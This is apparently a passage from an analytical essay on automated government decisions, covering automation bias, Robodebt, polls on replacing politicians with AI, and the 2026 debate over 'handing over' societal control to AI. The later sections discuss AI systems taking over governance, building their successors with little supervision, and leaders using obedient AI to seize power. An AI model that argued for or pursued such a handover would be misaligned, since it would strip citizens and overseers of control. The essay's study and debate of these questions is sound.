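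People often do badly at overseeing automated systems. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced classified about 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He warned that such rules can make a flawed system look safe and let its makers avoid responsibility.

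Other evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computer's risk score. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family, whereas in the radiology experiment the suggestion was based on the same image the reader saw.

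Robodebt differed from the practice it replaced in the same way. Compliance officers had previously been able to phone an employer and find out what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. An official who only rechecked Robodebt's averaging would have confirmed every false debt. A useful reviewer therefore needs new information, enough time to consider it and permission to disagree. Providing this for every case would use up much of the money automation saves, so governments may do better to review a random sample thoroughly than to review every case briefly.

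Even good reviews of individual cases can leave a bad rule in place, as Australia's tribunals did. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) wants reviewers to have the power to correct "both outcomes and rules". Abiri argues that when automation weakens reason-giving, participation and review, the harm to a state goes beyond a few errors, because people stop regarding its power as rightful. This argument concerns whether people accept the state's power, which is a separate question from whether the state has a right to rule.

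### Simple software and more capable AI

These cases are a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong, because systems that work, such as software that pays pensions on time, rarely lead to inquiries or lawsuits. The cases also provide little evidence about how well advanced AI would make decisions. A current system could read millions of payslips and ask employers about the missing ones, which would have prevented most of Robodebt's factual errors.

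The Australian and Dutch cases are better evidence about accountability. In both countries, some people inside the government knew early on that something was wrong, but their warnings changed nothing. Lawyers, judges, journalists and members of parliament whom the agencies did not control got the mistakes corrected. An AI system might report its own mistakes more honestly than those agencies did, if its designers wanted it to. But a government that also replaced its judges and auditors with copies of that system would lose the kind of outsiders who eventually stopped Robodebt.

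## What the public, governments and AI developers say

Neither the Australian nor the Dutch government held a vote on whether software should help decide who had been overpaid. Pollsters have asked people about delegating much more than this. Some of their questions were narrower than the resulting headlines, which presented the answers as a wish to replace politicians with AI. One of these questions was worded in a way that encouraged people to say yes.

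### Two European polls

In January 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Twenty-five percent were somewhat or totally in favour (*European Tech Insights 2019*).

IE University headlined its press release *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, although the survey question did not mention politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* likewise reported that a quarter of people wanted AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians". But a respondent may have said yes while imagining an AI working under a minister, or said no despite trusting politicians even less than AI.

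The respondents were paid members of an online panel, matched to each country's population by age and gender. People who answer online surveys for money may be more at ease with technology than the general population. The researchers aimed for 300 answers per country and reported a margin of error of 3 percent, but the margin for a sample of 300 is nearer 5 or 6 points. The gap between Spain and Germany could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Portugal, at 19 percent, and the Netherlands, at 43, almost certainly is not. The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the eight national figures, which average 29 percent, with only Portugal's below 25.

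For *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)*, IE University asked people about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving their seats to an AI algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour (16 percent strongly and 35 percent somewhat). Support was above 60 percent among people aged 25 to 34, while most people over 55 were opposed. In China 75 percent were in favour, and in the United States 60 percent were opposed. According to NBC Washington, the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 per country.

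IE University's press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* overstated what the question proposed, which would have left some human members in place. The 51 percent figure matches an unweighted average of the nine European countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting by population gives just under 50 percent.

Six countries took part in both polls:

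| Country | In favour, 2019 question | In favour, 2021 question |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

This table does not show a surge of enthusiasm for AI rule, because the 2021 question combined two proposals. The first, cutting the number of parliamentarians, is popular without any AI. In a September 2020 referendum, about 70 percent of Italian voters approved a cut from 945 to 600. The second came with a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, so a landlord and a tenant could both say yes, each imagining an AI that took their side on rent control.

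Another question in the 2021 poll suggests that the wording mattered. The researchers told people that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI make certain decisions about them. Only about a third of Europeans chose the AI for a work visa, and 30 percent for their welfare payments. Many people who liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament evidently did not want one handling their own case. They may have cared more about their income than about a parliamentary seat, or they may have answered differently because this time the researchers named the human alternative.

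### How far distrust of politicians explains the answers

The researchers attributed the results mainly to disappointment with politics. In 2019 Diego Rubio, who directed the university's Center for the Governance of Change, said that support for AI "probably relates to the growing mistrust" of governments and politicians. His colleague Oscar Jonsson, quoted in Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy as a form of governance".

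The national figures fit this explanation only in part. The Dutch supported AI most in 2019, although they trust their government more than most Europeans do. Once the question mentioned parliamentarians, support more than doubled in Spain, Italy and France, where trust in politicians is low, and barely changed in the Netherlands, as one would expect if people were partly expressing distrust of their representatives. But support did not change in Britain either, where few people trust politicians. The pandemic and the change of sample may also have affected the results, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

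If distrust does explain much of the support, an AI government is only one possible remedy. When the university asked in 2021 what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans put ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last. Albania's government appealed to the same wish when it promised that Diella would make public tenders free of corruption. A country could also try to reduce corruption with better auditors and independent prosecutors.

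### More recent polls

Later surveys have found that support for AI depends heavily on the task. In the university's 2024 survey, 79 percent of Europeans supported using AI for public services such as managing traffic, but most opposed it for sensitive decisions such as parole, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 would trust an AI app to vote for them, which suggests that some people would use Lavi's personal delegates. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) reports that 74 percent of public servants worried about the misuse of AI in elections, compared with 40 percent of Europeans generally.

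Americans make a similar distinction. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults what role AI should play in various activities. Roughly seven in ten accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but a majority wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. "No role" would exclude even advice, so some of these people were rejecting uses of AI that governments have already adopted.

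Handing political decisions to AI would require systems far more capable than those most survey respondents have used, and many people do not want anyone to build such systems yet. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute had an interest in that result, and most respondents had probably not thought about the subject for long. But the margin was large, and only about 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

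Polls about AI in 2026 also reflect its effects on daily life. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 percent worried that data centres would raise their electricity costs. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still welcome an AI that processes tax refunds quickly. Such surveys measure how people feel about the industry, and they are poor evidence of which decisions people would delegate to AI.

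### Experiments that change who decides

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of the same decision. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the description, whereas an ordinary poll cannot show why people answer as they do.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich divided 572 people into three groups. One group read about EU decisions made by politicians, the second about decisions made by an AI system alone, and the third about decisions made by politicians and an AI system together. Participants then rated how much citizens could influence the decisions, how fair and open the process was, and how likely the results were to be good.

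Participants rated politicians deciding alone highest on citizens' influence. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly on process and results as politicians working without it, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They were much less enthusiastic about AI than the headlines of 2019 and 2021 suggest, most likely because the experiment made them consider how a decision was reached as well as their annoyance with politicians.

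In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues had British participants divide influence over public decisions among several groups. Participants wanted AI to have some influence, but considerably less than politicians, civil servants, experts or ordinary citizens. They were more willing to involve AI in less ideological decisions. Their answers roughly match Tucker's distinction for independent agencies between technical work under an agreed goal and choices about values.

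The most useful experiment on delegation is *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr. Participants read descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. When the descriptions stressed efficiency, people trusted the institution more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions also included the risk that the AI's decisions would be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

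A poll that mentions only the benefits of AI government will probably overstate how many people would support it after a debate in which opponents raised the risks. A poll that mentions only the risks would likewise understate support. Neither measures a fixed opinion, because most people have never had to decide whether an AI should set their taxes.

Experience with AI may change the public's views. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told some of 1,850 Germans that AI would help run a public discussion and others that humans would run it. People who expected AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Yet in the experiments with the Habermas Machine, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. People may dislike the idea of such a system more than what it produces. Support could rise as they use it, or fall after one well-publicised failure.

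### What approval can and cannot give

Researchers in this field often call their measure "perceived legitimacy", which headline writers tend to shorten to "legitimacy". Starke and Lünich measured whether people regarded a decision-maker as rightful. People can be wrong about that, or can accept a ruler because the alternatives look worse. In China, for example, 75 percent supported giving some seats in the national parliament to an algorithm. Chinese citizens do not choose that parliament in competitive elections, so they would lose little influence. Their answers don't show whether the algorithm would have a right to the seats.

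Public rejection is equally inconclusive. Courts sometimes protect unpopular defendants against the wishes of nearly everyone, and an unfavorable poll does not remove their right to do so. If a legislature lawfully gave an AI system a narrow, revocable mandate, 60 percent disapproval in a survey would be a strong political reason to reconsider the mandate, but would not make it unlawful.

A poll also lacks most of what gives a vote its authority. Nobody campaigns, respondents bear no consequences, and the losing side gets no chance to win next time. Even a referendum would face the problems of consent that a permanent handover raises.

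### The "silent consensus"

Public opinion may determine what governments permit, but in the meantime the staff of a few companies decide what to build. These employees' views became the subject of a public dispute in late 2026.

In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he despised the "silent consensus" that human control is doomed. According to the Harvard Crimson, his main argument was that people who hold this view have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

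This is a fair point about forecasts of mass unemployment, but it is less relevant to political power. AI could take over the decisions of a few hundred senior officials without any visible effect on the labour market. Ball conceded that he might be wrong. He thought much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on November 18, with a note that the views were his own. It appeared on a blog that his team had started in August. He wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that the blog's posts would not state company positions. The essay came out the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, first sold shares to the public.

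Nobody knows how many people in the AI safety community support handover. Williams reports an informal estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent do, and that support is higher inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when *Handing over humanity* appeared, and the essay describes conversations there, without a sample or a standard question. Such conversations are good evidence that more than a few eccentrics hold the view, but they can't show whether the share is 35 percent or 15. A listener may also easily count people who merely expect a handover among those who want one.

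The word "handoverism" spread quickly anyway. Parekh credits the investor Bill Gurley with bringing it to a much wider audience on November 16, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### The report on Anthropic and Amodei's denial

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had by then joined in, calling a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference in November, according to Castro. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

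In Axios on November 25, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will one day give authority to superintelligent systems, and often ought to, as long as they can do it safely. The sources were anonymous "people familiar with internal discussions". Reporters often need such sources because employees can lose their jobs for talking, but readers cannot tell how many employees held the view, how senior they were, or whether "authority" meant control of a laboratory or of a country.

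The rest of the evidence was public. A presentation slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that people would want AI to take over when lives or safety were at stake. The same month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

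Mills reported that Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had called for human control of AI in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the words Altman had used. Amodei compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy, which might also be more efficient.

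Amodei rejected the phrase "surrendering human free will", which Axios had used in its headline. The article itself made the weaker claim that people at Anthropic favoured giving up some decision-making power, and it was mostly about employees other than Amodei, so the denial does not directly contradict it. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the story.

### Governing and completing tasks

Amodei mainly objected that the article blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he described his view of such automation as mixed. He thought it would often save lives, but that society might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to keep AI from developing its successors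 with too little supervision.

The distinction works for his own examples. Someone who lets an AI system design a drug gives it no power over other people, and a regulator still decides whether anyone may sell the drug. The distinction is less helpful in government, where the work often consists of completing tasks. Preparing next year's tax schedule from beginning to end is a task, but whoever completes it has governed if the schedule takes effect without a vote. The same is true of choosing military targets, and of distributing an economy's resources as in Amodei's 2024 essay. These cases differ from drug design in whether other people must obey the result and whether somebody else can reject it first.

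By that test, his denial clearly rules out a permanent AI government and probably also one that can be removed. It doesn't settle how much a legislature might delegate by a revocable mandate, since delegating that way is arguably a legitimate democratic process.

Delegated tasks can also add up to a shift in control. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's filing for its share sale. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another fully autonomously, but he did not say how much autonomy would be too much. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal by Apollo Research that companies report to the government how much of their model development they have automated. Outsiders would learn more about how control is shifting from such figures than from any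 executive's statement of principle.

### Whether to believe him

Williams does not believe the denial, arguing that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's own writing and that other leaders of Anthropic have supported it much more explicitly. Williams adds that handover is a mainstream view among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with the available resources and has considerable influence at Anthropic.

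The writings are the best evidence because anyone can read them, but they contain remarks on both sides. Statements by colleagues are good evidence of opinion within the company but weaker evidence of Amodei's views, since he may disagree. The influence of effective altruism is even weaker evidence, because members of the movement differ and Amodei has stated his own position.

Mowshowitz reached the opposite conclusion from the same public record. To his knowledge, the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, and Opus, one of Anthropic's models, identified no clear exception. The closest was the "god in a box" slide, which he traced to a 2023 presentation and doubted had full corporate approval. He added that people will of course leave some decisions to AI, as he did whenever he let Claude write code.

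The two writers are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz tested whether Amodei had been consistent in public, and the evidence that he had is fairly good. Williams wants to know what Amodei really favours and what his company will do, and public consistency cannot establish either.

Amodei's denial does not settle the matter, because he had strong reasons to issue it whether or not it was true. Anthropic had been public for about a week, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he wrote. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash.

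Amodei's rivals had reasons of their own, since a company that is behind can gain by presenting the leader as a threat to human freedom. Mowshowitz thinks that when the Axios article cited "top AI executives", it was largely describing a line that often comes from OpenAI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans, according to Constantin. Amodei's accusation is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI and Meta are also trying to build systems that do more and more work without supervision, but it applies to Anthropic too.

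*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei says, a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it at all, and that nobody has held a vote on that. AI differs from the steam engine and the smartphone, which countries didn't vote on either, because some of its makers have warned that it might kill everyone. The 2025 survey on superhuman AI suggests that many Americans would like to be asked whether it should be built.

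Lovely also recalls a February 2026 interview in which Amodei discussed letting representative governments contribute to Claude's constitution and said, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." That is in tension with his later statement that society should never give up legitimacy for efficiency. In his defence, a company that writes its own document does not prevent a parliament from passing a law about it. In September he also said he would welcome some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. He expected that to take years, but thought the kind of AI that worried him might arrive much sooner.

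### The Pope and the presidents

Politicians and religious leaders have also started to take positions. In the same week as the Axios article, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who may run for president in 2028, said that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

In an address to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

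His first principle would rule out the plan in *AI 2040* to give an aligned AI the final say over weapons. The principle's effect on lesser delegations depends on what counts as oversight. A doctor who supervises an automated ventilator meets the standard, and on a loose reading, an official who approves every decision a computer recommends does too.

The warning about personhood is persuasive where money or punishment is at stake. If an AI minister could sign contracts in its own name, the people who ran it might blame it for a rigged tender, and a court could not usefully fine or imprison a program. But young children have rights without being responsible for public decisions, so an AI system with interests of its own could in principle have some protection without anyone else escaping blame.

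The Pope's argument is about responsibility and does not favour democracy over other forms of human rule. A king who personally approved every execution would satisfy it. His encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, has authority for Catholics as religious teaching, but it does not bind any government or company. He seemed aware of this, since he told the scientists that many of the right principles are already known but that the institutions to apply them, especially international ones, are missing.

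Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and three accounts of their talks differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

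None of this obliges either country to change any weapon or computer system. "Involved" is a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list is involved in every strike. "Control" is stronger, but without a definition each government can decide whether it has complied, and neither has agreed to let the other check. Xi's 2024 statement with Joe Biden was also unenforceable, though it at least concerned one identifiable decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

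"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. A leader who used obedient AI systems to seize power, as Davidson and colleagues fear, would still have AI under human control. Anyone promising democratic control would have to specify who may give the system orders, who may see its records and who can take it away from the person in charge.

The vague statements may still have some use. A diplomat can quote them when the other side deploys a system that selects and attacks targets by itself, and a government that has publicly praised human control may find it slightly more embarrassing to abandon. After an earlier summit, in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use that dialogue to agree on what "control" requires, starting with the weapons both countries already have.
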